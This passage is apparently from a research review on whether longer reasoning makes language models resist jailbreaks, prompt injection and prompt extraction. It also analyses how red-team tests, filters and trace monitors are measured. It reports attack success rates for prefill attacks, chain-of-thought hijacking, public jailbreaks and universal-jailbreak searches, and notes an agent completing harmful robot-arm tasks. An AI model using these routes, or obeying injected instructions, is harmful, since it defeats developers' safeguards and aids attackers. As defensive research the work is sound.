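Most of the tasks had unambiguous rules, so judging whether an attack had worked did not require interpreting a policy. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. In another task, the model answered a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

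Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more resources and less often when the model thought for longer. In many of these tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero. This held for a fixed attack that supplied many examples of the wrong behaviour and for an attacking model that revised its approach up to 25 times. Longer thinking usually helped even when the attacker could directly optimise the numbers that represent the input inside the model, but a strong enough version of that attack still worked at the budgets tested.

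When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 7, the ASR was low at the smallest thinking budgets, rose as the budget grew, and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little room to think could not carry out the attacker's instruction. An attack of this kind succeeds only if the model goes along with the instruction and can carry it out, and thinking can affect both.

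Requests for harmful information gave mixed results. With 60 harmful questions and a fixed set of 35 jailbreaks, almost every increase in thinking made the responses safer. But when an attacking model could reword the questions freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every amount of thinking tested. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and OpenAI's policies. The attacker usually began by removing the signs of bad intent, which left a question that the policies may allow a model to answer. This explanation is plausible, since thinking longer about a policy won't produce a refusal that the policy doesn't require. But it is based on a reading of sample responses, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks produced harmless answers.

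In a more realistic test, 40 human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five thinking budgets, without knowing which one they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each budget. The researchers then tried each set of prompts at the other four budgets.

| Requested budget | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
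| Prompts from other budgets that also worked (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

Attackers had to work about twice as hard against the highest budget as against the lowest, but they still succeeded. With 20 successes per level, each average is uncertain by roughly a fifth, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable. The bottom row slightly overstates the benefit of long thinking, because the lowest budget was tested only on prompts that had beaten longer thinking and the highest only on prompts that had beaten shorter thinking. The two sets of 80 prompts share 60, though, so the difference in prompts probably explains only part of the gap.

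An effort setting also doesn't guarantee how long a model thinks, because an attacker can induce it to think less. Zaremba and colleagues tested such an attack, which worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. Developers can watch for it because an unusually short trace is easy to detect.

### Four conditions for thinking to help

Zaremba and colleagues list four things that a model needs if it is to respond safely under attack:

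1. It can separate the parts of its input, so that it knows which text is an instruction, which is data, and whose instructions take priority.
2. Safety specifications exist that settle what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those specifications, from training or because they are in the prompt.
4. It can apply them to unfamiliar cases, including cases that an attacker has designed.

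They claim only that longer thinking helps with the fourth condition, not that it solves it. Their mathematics tasks meet most of the other conditions, because the prompt states the rule and marks the text to ignore. The reworded misuse questions don't meet the second condition. The paper compares the model to a judge and the specification to the law, and a judge with more time can apply a clear law more reliably but can't fill gaps in the law.

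### Assigned budgets and natural length

Comparing ordinary traces of different lengths takes less work than varying the thinking budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the prompt also affects how long the model thinks. Suppose half of a set of attacks are easy to recognise, produce traces of 1,000 tokens and succeed 5% of the time, while the other half are confusing, produce traces of 4,000 tokens and succeed 40% of the time. Longer traces would then be associated with more successful attacks, even if doubling the budget would halve the ASR for both kinds.

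This reversal appears in Zaremba and colleagues' data. Requesting more thinking lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on average, but among responses at the same requested level, the longest 5% of traces usually had a higher ASR than traces of median length. The researchers describe models caught in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". An attacker can also cause the extra length. Fortune (2025) reported on attacks that pad a request with unrelated reasoning, and their success rate rose from 27% to 80% or more as the reasoning grew longer.

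Correlations across models are no safer. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and planted malicious instructions in the files and output they read. Models whose normal runs were longer fell for the attacks more often, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model the correlation was about zero. Something else that differs between the models probably explains the link. (The lengths here are those of whole runs, not of reasoning traces.)

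Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the budget and comparing responses by the level they requested. Many of Zaremba and colleagues' graphs appear to sort responses by the computation actually used, with gaps where too few responses used a given amount. For the attacking model that revises its attempts, the graphs show the computation used over a whole series of attempts, which ends at the first success. If that count is a total, a model that resists all 25 attempts will show more computation because it answered more often. In the human red-teaming, the researchers compare requested levels, which avoids both problems, and they find a more modest effect.

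Even an assigned thinking budget may change more than the length of a model's reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) points out that an effort setting could also affect a model's style of response or how readily it recalls its safety rules. The experiment shows the effect of the setting, and the extra text may account for only part of that effect.

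### Smaller open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to vary the length of the reasoning traces from 100 to 16,000 tokens and tested three kinds of attack.

- Under prompt injection, QwQ-32B ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest.
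- In prompt extraction, a user tries to obtain a secret from the model's instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest.
- For plain harmful requests, the budget made little difference. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% throughout.

This matches the o1 results closely. In the two tasks where thinking helped, the prompt specified what to ignore or keep secret. In the third, the models had to rely on rules they had learned. The flat result also fits *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, in which later thinking often had little influence on whether a model refused. The third task contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether over-refusal changed with the budget.

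QwQ's rise from 35% to 75% may overstate the benefit of longer thinking. The model normally writes long traces, so a limit of 100 tokens cuts it off almost as soon as it begins. Part of the gain may come from removing that interruption, and a model trained to answer at once might do better than QwQ does at 100 tokens. An effort setting that the model has learned to follow would limit its thinking with less disruption.

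### When the trace itself can do harm

Wu and colleagues then scored the traces instead of the final answers, and the relation reversed, with scores falling as the models thought longer. Under prompt injection, the distilled model R1-Qwen-14B had a clean trace about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its score for prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' scores for harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

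The paper calls this an "inverse scaling law" and gives a short argument for it. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being one that the attacker wants, whatever came before, then

probability of at least one such token in *L* tokens ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. The argument is sound, but it applies to any unwanted word in any long text, including a forbidden answer that a model writes down while explaining why it must leave it out. It therefore doesn't show that the model's judgement gets worse.

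No attacker in this experiment read and used a trace, so whether the reversal matters depends on what an attacker could do with the text, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output, so a stray phrase in the trace does little damage. But a password in a visible trace is exposed even if the answer omits it, and a trace can contain harmful instructions that don't appear in the answer.

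Hiding the trace solves only part of this problem. Some models can call outside tools while they think, so a planted instruction can cause harm before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools inside the trace. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack when it thought for 100 tokens, but about 87% at 8,000. The models had no such tools, so the result only suggests what might happen with models that do. Hidden traces can also leak. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

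### When the model misreads its input

The most persistent exception in the o1 study involved images that attackers had altered to make models misidentify them. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) reports that the attack success rate on one such set fell only from 46% to 39% at the largest budget shown, even though the attackers had not designed the images for o1.

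An example from McDonald and colleagues suggests why. They showed an altered photograph of a water bird to LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with no training against such attacks, and the model described a person swimming. They then gave that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the subject. Claude chose "seashore" whether it thought briefly or at length, because the description didn't mention the bird.

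They propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. A model that already copes somewhat with attacks should therefore gain more from thinking than one that doesn't. To test this, they compared three models from the LLaVA family. LLaVA-v1.5 averaged 1.0% on a set of image tasks under attack. FARE-LLaVA, whose image-processing part had some training on altered images, averaged 20.1%. Delta2-LLaVA, which had much more of this training, averaged 61.5%.

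#### Supplying the right text

The first experiment tests whether having the right words present is enough to resist an attack. Each model received an image containing an insulting sentence, and an attacker with access to the model's internals altered the pixels to make the model repeat the sentence. In one condition, the prompt included a rule to describe only the non-text parts of the image. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reply, an accurate description that already satisfied the rule, so the model only had to stop there.

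The table shows how unlikely the attacker's sentence was under each model after 300 rounds of alteration, on a logarithmic scale where higher is safer. As a control, the researchers replaced the description with random text of the same length.

| Model | Description, no rule | Description and rule | Random text, no rule | Random text and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 (low robustness) | 2.0 | Attack succeeded | 6.2 | Attack succeeded |
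| FARE-LLaVA (medium) | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA (high) | 12.4 | 21.1 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

With the description in place, the rule did not help the low- and medium-robustness models but greatly strengthened the third, Delta2-LLaVA. Replacing the description with random text removed nearly all of that benefit, and without any text the rule had little effect even on Delta2-LLaVA. The large gain thus required the rule, text that satisfied it, and a model robust enough to connect the two. Each figure averages only two runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the increase from 12.4 to 21.1 is far larger than the variation between runs.

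Similarly, a reasoning trace that states the right rule may protect a model only if the model can still act on that rule under attack. This is an analogy, since these models wrote no trace.

#### Adding computation

Next, the researchers repeated a reminder about the correct content of the image up to five times and counted how many rounds of alteration the attacker needed. With strong alterations, five reminders raised the average from 6.2 to 7.4 rounds for LLaVA-v1.5, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA. With alterations a quarter as large, FARE-LLaVA's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2. A model that gains little against a strong attack can therefore gain more against a weaker one, as the hypothesis predicts. However, repeating the reminder lengthens the prompt, not the model's thinking, and the paper's title uses "inference compute" to cover both.

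Two further experiments had models write out their reasoning. In one, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the altered images from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two as improvements, because the first missed their 1% significance threshold. Missing the threshold doesn't show that reasoning helped LLaVA-v1.5 less than the other models. The test used 200 images, so LLaVA-v1.5's gain of 6.5 points was six images smaller than FARE-LLaVA's gain of 9.5 points.

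The other experiment is the best test of the effect of thinking itself. It forced InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images, to produce reasoning traces of up to thousands of tokens. Longer thinking brought a significant gain only after the researchers trained the model's image-processing component on altered images.

However, some versions of that training produced models that did better under attack with almost no thinking but gained less from thinking more. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement. The hypothesis may therefore hold best for the least robust models, since a model that can't make sense of the input gains nothing from thinking about it.

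### Fitting the three studies together

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Zaremba et al. and Wu et al. agree when they measure the same thing. Longer thinking protects the final answer when the prompt contains a clear rule, but helps much less with harmful requests when the rule for handling them is vague. Wu et al. found a reversal because they counted harm in the trace, so that result applies to systems where an attacker can read the trace or trigger actions from it.

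Initial robustness explains a different set of failures. When a model is asked to name what is in an altered photograph, the rule is clear and the attacker doesn't see the model's reasoning, but the model starts by misperceiving the image. The work on images suggests adding accurate perception to Zaremba and colleagues' four conditions. It is less certain whether text attacks can corrupt a model's understanding in the same way, because McDonald and colleagues tested only models that take images.

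### Effort settings in 2026 studies

Three studies from 2026 vary the effort setting on newer OpenAI models, and their curves differ in shape. Fu and colleagues spread the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so that GPT-OSS-120B had to work out the aim. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write prompt injections, then used it without further training against GPT-5.6-Terra at each effort level. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-6-Astra control a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks that could end in harm.

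| Model and test | ASR, low effort (%) | ASR, medium effort (%) | ASR, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, scattered request, no other text | 28 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, scattered request, 64,000 tokens of text | 88 | 60 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, injection, single attempt | 19.4 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, injection, any of ten attempts | 48.4 | 45.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-6-Astra, robot arm | 72.2 | 75.0 | 94.3 |

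Fu and colleagues found that longer thinking greatly helped with harmful requests, whereas Wu and colleagues found no benefit. The difference is probably that Fu and colleagues split each request into pieces, so the model had to work out its aim. GPT-OSS-120B almost never complied when the same requests appeared in full, so the rule was clear once the model had recognised the aim. The traces of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B support this explanation. At low effort, 73% of its responses failed because the model combined the pieces without noticing that the result was harmful, compared with 13% at high effort. The share of responses that gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20% to 10%. Fu and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if it gets the highest harm score, so some "safe" responses may still have given partial help.

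The curve for GPT-5.6-Terra is nearly flat, although the 2025 studies found the clearest gains against prompt injection. Yin and colleagues saw a larger drop in one part of a second benchmark, where single attack attempts on workplace-chat tasks succeeded 63.1% of the time at low effort and 51.4% at high. The effect may be weak because the attacker had trained against this model, while the earlier studies mostly planted simpler instructions. Another possible reason is that the model fails to meet Zaremba and colleagues' first condition. If it has already mistaken planted text for a legitimate instruction, more thinking may only help it carry the instruction out.

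Something close to that happened with the robot arm. GPT-6-Astra refused nothing at any effort level, so its ASR measures only how often it completed the harmful action, which was in 26 of 36 tasks at low effort and 33 of 35 at high effort. On tasks where the user openly asked for something harmful, success rose from 50% to 100%, though there were at most eight of these. More thinking made the agent better at completing the tasks but no more likely to refuse. Similarly, the o1 models needed some time to think before they could multiply an answer by 7.

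Tests that only switch thinking on or off also give reason to doubt that thinking reliably protects agents. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that in nearly every scenario, attacks on Alibaba's Qwen-Flash succeeded more often with thinking on. With safeguards on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking on and 0% with it off, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's May 2026 system card. The difference for Claude is tiny, and neither comparison shows what a larger thinking budget would do.

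Yin and colleagues ran their main experiments at medium effort and did not retrain the attacker for the other levels. Their nearly flat curve therefore shows how well one attack transfers between effort levels. An attacker trained against the high setting might do better there, which would make the benefit of extra thinking even smaller.

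## Red-teaming with fixed prompts and with attackers that adapt

The choice of attack can change a model's attack success rate (ASR) far more than its thinking budget does. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October 2026, is an extreme case. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied with 0.3% of requests. When they controlled the opening of its answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. In another test by the evaluation company Arena, the model complied with dangerous requests in 8.4% of runs.

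### What goes into a red-team test

A tester has to choose the harmful goals, what the attacker can control, how many attempts it gets, the attack method, the judge, and the stopping rule. Any of these choices can change the result.

凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena went through 180,000 conversations with real users and picked 735 requests that a model should refuse to use as goals. Arena then had 15 open models work on these goals with tools, in a sandbox with no internet connection. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, more often for scams (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%), so a test with more scams would have produced a higher average. The choice of goals may also explain part of the gap between Kimi's 8.4% here and its 0.3% on direct requests, since a request for help with a chemical weapon is unusually easy to recognise. Giving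 the model tools may explain some of it too.

An attacker's access can range from the user's message alone to the system prompt, the opening of the answer or the weights. A company that runs its own model can restrict this access and put filters around the model, but it can't enforce either once anyone can download the weights. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, point out that open-weight models must depend mainly on internal safeguards, while closed models typically rely on external ones. Open-weight models are therefore better for studying a trained deliberative layer, because there are fewer other layers to confuse with it.

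Measured compliance also rises with the number of tries. Arena ran every request five times. On average, a model carried out 28.8% of requests at least once, nearly double the rate for a single run. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, carried out 68.3% at least once in five runs, against 44.2% in a single run. Testers also disagree about what counts as one try. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, counts every message that a contestant sends as an attempt, so an attack that needs ten messages counts as one success in ten.

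Some judges score responses on a scale. On one Scale Labs leaderboard, judges answer a list of questions about each response, and the harm score is the share of questions to which a majority of judges answer yes. A half-useful answer gets about half the maximum score, whereas a judge with only two labels has to call it a success or a failure.

The stopping rule sets what the attacker must achieve. For Gray Swan's weapons benchmarks, a single break is enough. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI sets a harder target. The attacker must find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model could do badly on Gray Swan's measure and well on FAR.AI's if many different attacks each worked on only a few requests.

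Even two tests with the same name can differ in these choices. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a version that sends 400 harmful requests directly to the model and grades the replies with a classifier. The original HarmBench disguises the requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier. A low ASR on the direct version shows only that a model refuses plain requests. The lab also lists that version as saturated, so it no longer distinguishes the better models from one another.

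### Why a layer can pass old prompts and fail new ones

Fixed prompts take few resources to run, are the same for every model, and let other researchers repeat the test. They are nearly indispensable for an ablation because the attacks stay the same while the system changes.

Fixed prompt sets measure a model's average performance, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a harmful request and a deliberative layer recognizes all but ten. A benchmark of 50 disguises chosen at random will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and the layer will appear perfect. An attacker who tries the disguises in random order will need about 91 tries on average to find one that works, and can then reuse it for other requests. If the attacker can tell from the model's refusals which disguises came close, they will need fewer tries.

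Published prompts aren't a random sample, either. Developers can train on them, deliberately or not, which is why Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. Most of them, like the jailbreaks that OpenAI used on o1, were also written when the target models did not reason. Zvi thought that a model could detect most jailbreaks then in circulation by reasoning about whether the request was an attempted jailbreak. If that is right, o1's results show that deliberation defeats disguises meant for a model that answers immediately. They give much less reason to expect success against an attacker who knows that the model will deliberate. According to Zvi, OpenAI's researchers were fully aware of this limitation.

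Attacks aimed at the reasoning itself soon followed. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of them on HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded 94% of the time against o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% against Grok 3 mini.

*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these models on a fixed set of tasks and measured an ASR of 30% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap of more than 50 points does not isolate the effect of a purpose-built attack. But someone who had seen only the fixed-task results would have badly underestimated how often these models could fail.

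Old prompts can still do harm. The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a score of 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks from the JailbreakBench benchmark. But when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the same model in *Security Stress Test*, a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time without modification. An attack's success depends on how well it fits its target, and this one worked because the new version still had the old version's weakness. The benchmark evidently contained little that exploited that weakness.

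### Automated attackers

Researchers use "adaptive" to describe several different kinds of attack. The weakest form of persistence, which Arena used, is to repeat the same request, and this involves no adaptation. An attacker may also try many new attacks without learning from the results, or revise each attempt based on the last reply. The strongest attackers study the defence first and design an attack for it.

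FAR.AI's leaderboard is a large test in which the attacker searches without learning. Its researchers split known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software that recombines them. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with this software. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 to cover every domain and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000.

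A price is more informative than an attack success rate (ASR) because it includes the attacker's effort, but it still depends on who is attacking. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI reports that, for some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is also a lower bound only for this search method. A cleverer method might find a jailbreak for much less, and FAR.AI warns that the result "is not a certificate of safety".

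Attackers that revise their attempts usually do so over a conversation. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares attacks in a single message with attacks over several turns on 15 models:

| Type of attack | Lowest ASR among the models (%) | Highest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 2.19 | 64.91 |
| Several turns | 7.89 | 88.30 |

The most useful result is that the models rank differently in conversations than with single messages. Averages across the models would hide this. The ASR was more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models. A test with single messages therefore can't replace one with conversations, even for ranking models.

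The Nova results are also a reason not to treat every adaptive attack as the worst case. An attacker that revises its prompts can still be weak, and a low ASR may reflect its lack of skill. Pathmanathan and Huang's adaptive test of small models, for instance, used a single method and stopped after eight rounds. It shows more than a fixed list of prompts would, but a stronger attacker or more rounds could produce a higher ASR.

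Defences look weakest against attacks designed for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attackers have this advantage because the developer must commit to a defence first, and they can then study it for as long as they need. A deliberative layer is particularly exposed when its rules are public or its traces are visible, since an attacker can then read which considerations led to a refusal.

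### Human testers

People can invent attacks that no software contains, but their skill varies widely. In one of Gray Swan's tallies from its public contests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and produced 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per 100 messages. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Two companies that each hired ten testers could easily get very different results, and a small team that finds nothing may just lack someone skilled enough.

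Testers' familiarity with a model also affects the results. In a human red-teaming project at Scale Labs, testers practised by sending 212 prompts to three models outside the evaluation, so that the practice would not favour or harm any model on the leaderboard. Scale Labs acknowledges that its testers still knew some of the evaluated models well and could have targeted known weaknesses. A model that few people have used may therefore look safer only because testers know less about it.

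Zaremba and colleagues dealt with this in their human tests of o1-preview by hiding from the testers which thinking budget they faced. Gray Swan similarly keeps the models in its contests anonymous. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan then reuses attacks from its contests in its benchmarks. On its test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. This is a sensible compromise, because testers can try attacks devised by people on a new model the day it comes out, at little cost. However, the attacks no longer change once they enter the benchmark, so they will gradually become dated like any other fixed prompts.

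### FAR.AI's tests of two open models

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine's May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually informative because they reported the time and access each attack required. The requests used in the test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

| Attack | ASR (%) | Attacker's time (minutes) | What the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
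| None (direct request) | 0 | – | User's message |
| Public jailbreak for an earlier model | 100 | 15 | User's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6 | 45 | User's message and system prompt |
| Control of the answer's opening | 99.6 | 150 | Both of these and the start of the answer |

Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain. The most successful attack took the least time and needed the least access, so restricting access to the system prompt or to the opening of the answer would not have protected the model. All the attacks went through DeepSeek's own service, so any filters the company ran there also failed. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some jailbreaks get a model to comply but impair it too much to be useful.

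These results show that the failure exists and that it took a quarter of an hour to find. We can draw both conclusions without knowing how DeepSeek trained the model. A high ASR under a simple attack is in this sense the most solid result that red-teaming can produce, since it would still stand if the testers had missed a better attack.

The November test of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed the same pattern with a different attack. The researchers used one short text for every request, so the attacker needed no skill after the first success. Li and colleagues had found that controlling the opening of the answer did the most damage to the open models they tested. The Kimi result suggests that at least one leading developer had not solved this problem ten months later.

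How developers respond depends on what they can still change. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI and Google made fixes after FAR.AI disclosed problems to them, and those fixes improved the safety of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro includes no response from DeepSeek. As Struppek and colleagues note, a developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for those copies works indefinitely.

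As a precaution, Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training, including its reinforcement learning, before FAR.AI's test. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". British and American government testers, whose results NIST published, had found that the safeguards of Kimi K3 allowed help with developing exploits. Removing the knowledge limits what an attacker can obtain through a jailbreak even when every refusal fails, but an ASR doesn't measure this because it counts a poor answer the same as an expert one if the judge labels both as harmful.

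The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a framework for recording such differences. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it would rate each jailbreak by its scope, its ease of use and the capability it gives an attacker, much as security researchers rate software flaws. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would presumably score high on all three, while an attack that gets a vague answer to a single question would score low, even though both count equally towards an ASR.

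### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections, so a refusal from a commercial product may not come from the model itself.

*Toward a safer future* introduced Artificial Analysis' Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations. Four are public, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and the company wrote the fifth to test whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters such as bias and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context.

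Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with filters in place, and open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This imitates what a motivated attacker would face, so it suits a buyer who wants to know how a product behaves. It doesn't allow a fair comparison of the models themselves, because only the closed ones are tested with filters. The company therefore distinguishes refusals by the API (the interface through which software reaches a model) from refusals by the model.

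Distinguishing the service's blocks from the model's refusals is valuable, but it doesn't show what the model would have done with the blocked requests. Suppose a service's filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40 and answers ten. The system has refused 90%. The model has refused 75% of the requests that reached it, but those were the ones the filter missed, perhaps because they were well disguised. Without the filter, the model could have refused anywhere from 30% to 90% of all 100. Only a test with the filter off would settle this, which outsiders can rarely arrange for a closed model.

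Some testers make the problem worse in how they count blocks. The Scale Labs leaderboard that uses a list of questions gives a harm score of zero to a harmful prompt that the provider blocks, and it does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. Under these rules, a service that blocked every prompt would get perfect scores for both safety and usefulness. Few providers come close to blocking everything, but a strict filter still improves the safety score without lowering the usefulness score.

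A test's design can also confound the effects of deliberation and filtering. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared the same model on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active, and on a third party's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Any difference could come from the reasoning, the filter or both. Two more set-ups, each changing only one of these, would have been enough to separate their effects.

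Even when the tester can rule out filters, an attack success rate can't show whether deliberation helped unless there is a comparison run. Neither of FAR.AI's results has one. The DeepSeek result also doesn't show whether the model considered its rules and reached the wrong verdict or never considered them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in 12 pairs, and the reasoning model had the higher ASR in nine. Most of the counterparts were base models, however, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so the pairs differ in much more than reasoning. In the only pair that shares the same weights, Qwen3-32B had an ASR of 56.1% with thinking on and 53.8% with it off, a minor difference.

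An adaptive attacker complicates this kind of comparison. If researchers let it refine its prompts against the deliberating version and then reuse them on the version without deliberation, the prompts will fit the first version better, and deliberation will look less useful than it is. Refining the prompts against the version without deliberation makes deliberation look more useful than it is. The attacker therefore has to start afresh against each version, as it did in Cao and colleagues' PAIR test, and have the same number of tries. This takes more work than replaying a list, and because the two versions then face different prompts, chance plays a larger part in the difference between their results. Researchers can avoid that problem by also running a fixed set of prompts on both versions, but this tests only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

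## How deliberative layers fail

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a model fails, but not why. The model may not recognise that a request is harmful, or it may recognise this and help anyway. A developer would fix these two problems differently. To find the cause, researchers read the traces of failed responses and measure or alter activity inside the network.

Suppose a bookshop's assistant must not reveal how a novel ends, and a customer asks for the ending. The assistant could fail in any of these ways. It can plan a full summary in its trace and then give it. It can recite the ending in its trace and then decline to answer. Or it can plan a few remarks about the main character in its trace and then give away the ending in its answer.

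### Harm in the trace, the answer or both

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, call these failures "unsafe", "leak" and "escape".

| Failure | Trace | Answer | Checking only the answer | Checking only the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Harmful | Harmful | Detects it | Detects it |
| Leak | Harmful | Safe | Misses it | Detects it |
| Escape | Safe | Harmful | Detects it | Misses it |

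An escape by definition ends in a harmful answer, so the paper can't be right that checking only answers misses escapes as well as leaks. A monitor that reads only the trace misses escapes.

The researchers gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from seven public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two of the 15, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, also served as judges. They scored every reasoning trace and every answer, including their own, on 20 principles, such as privacy and physical harm, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). A trace or answer counted as harmful if the judges' average score reached 4 on any principle. The table shows eight of the models.

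| Model | Leaks (% of prompts) | Escapes (% of prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02 | 0.03 |

These rates include the lowest and highest in the study. They are low partly because many of the prompts drew only mild responses, but 3.05% of 41,000 prompts is still about 1,250 leaks.

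Weak models, at least, far more often accept the harmful aim in both the trace and the answer. On 2,000 further prompts from the same sources, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B produced 551 harmful traces and 587 harmful answers. If leaks were as frequent there as in the main test, only about 31 of the 551 harmful traces preceded a safe answer. Checking only the answers of such a model would reveal nearly all the prompts on which it fails.

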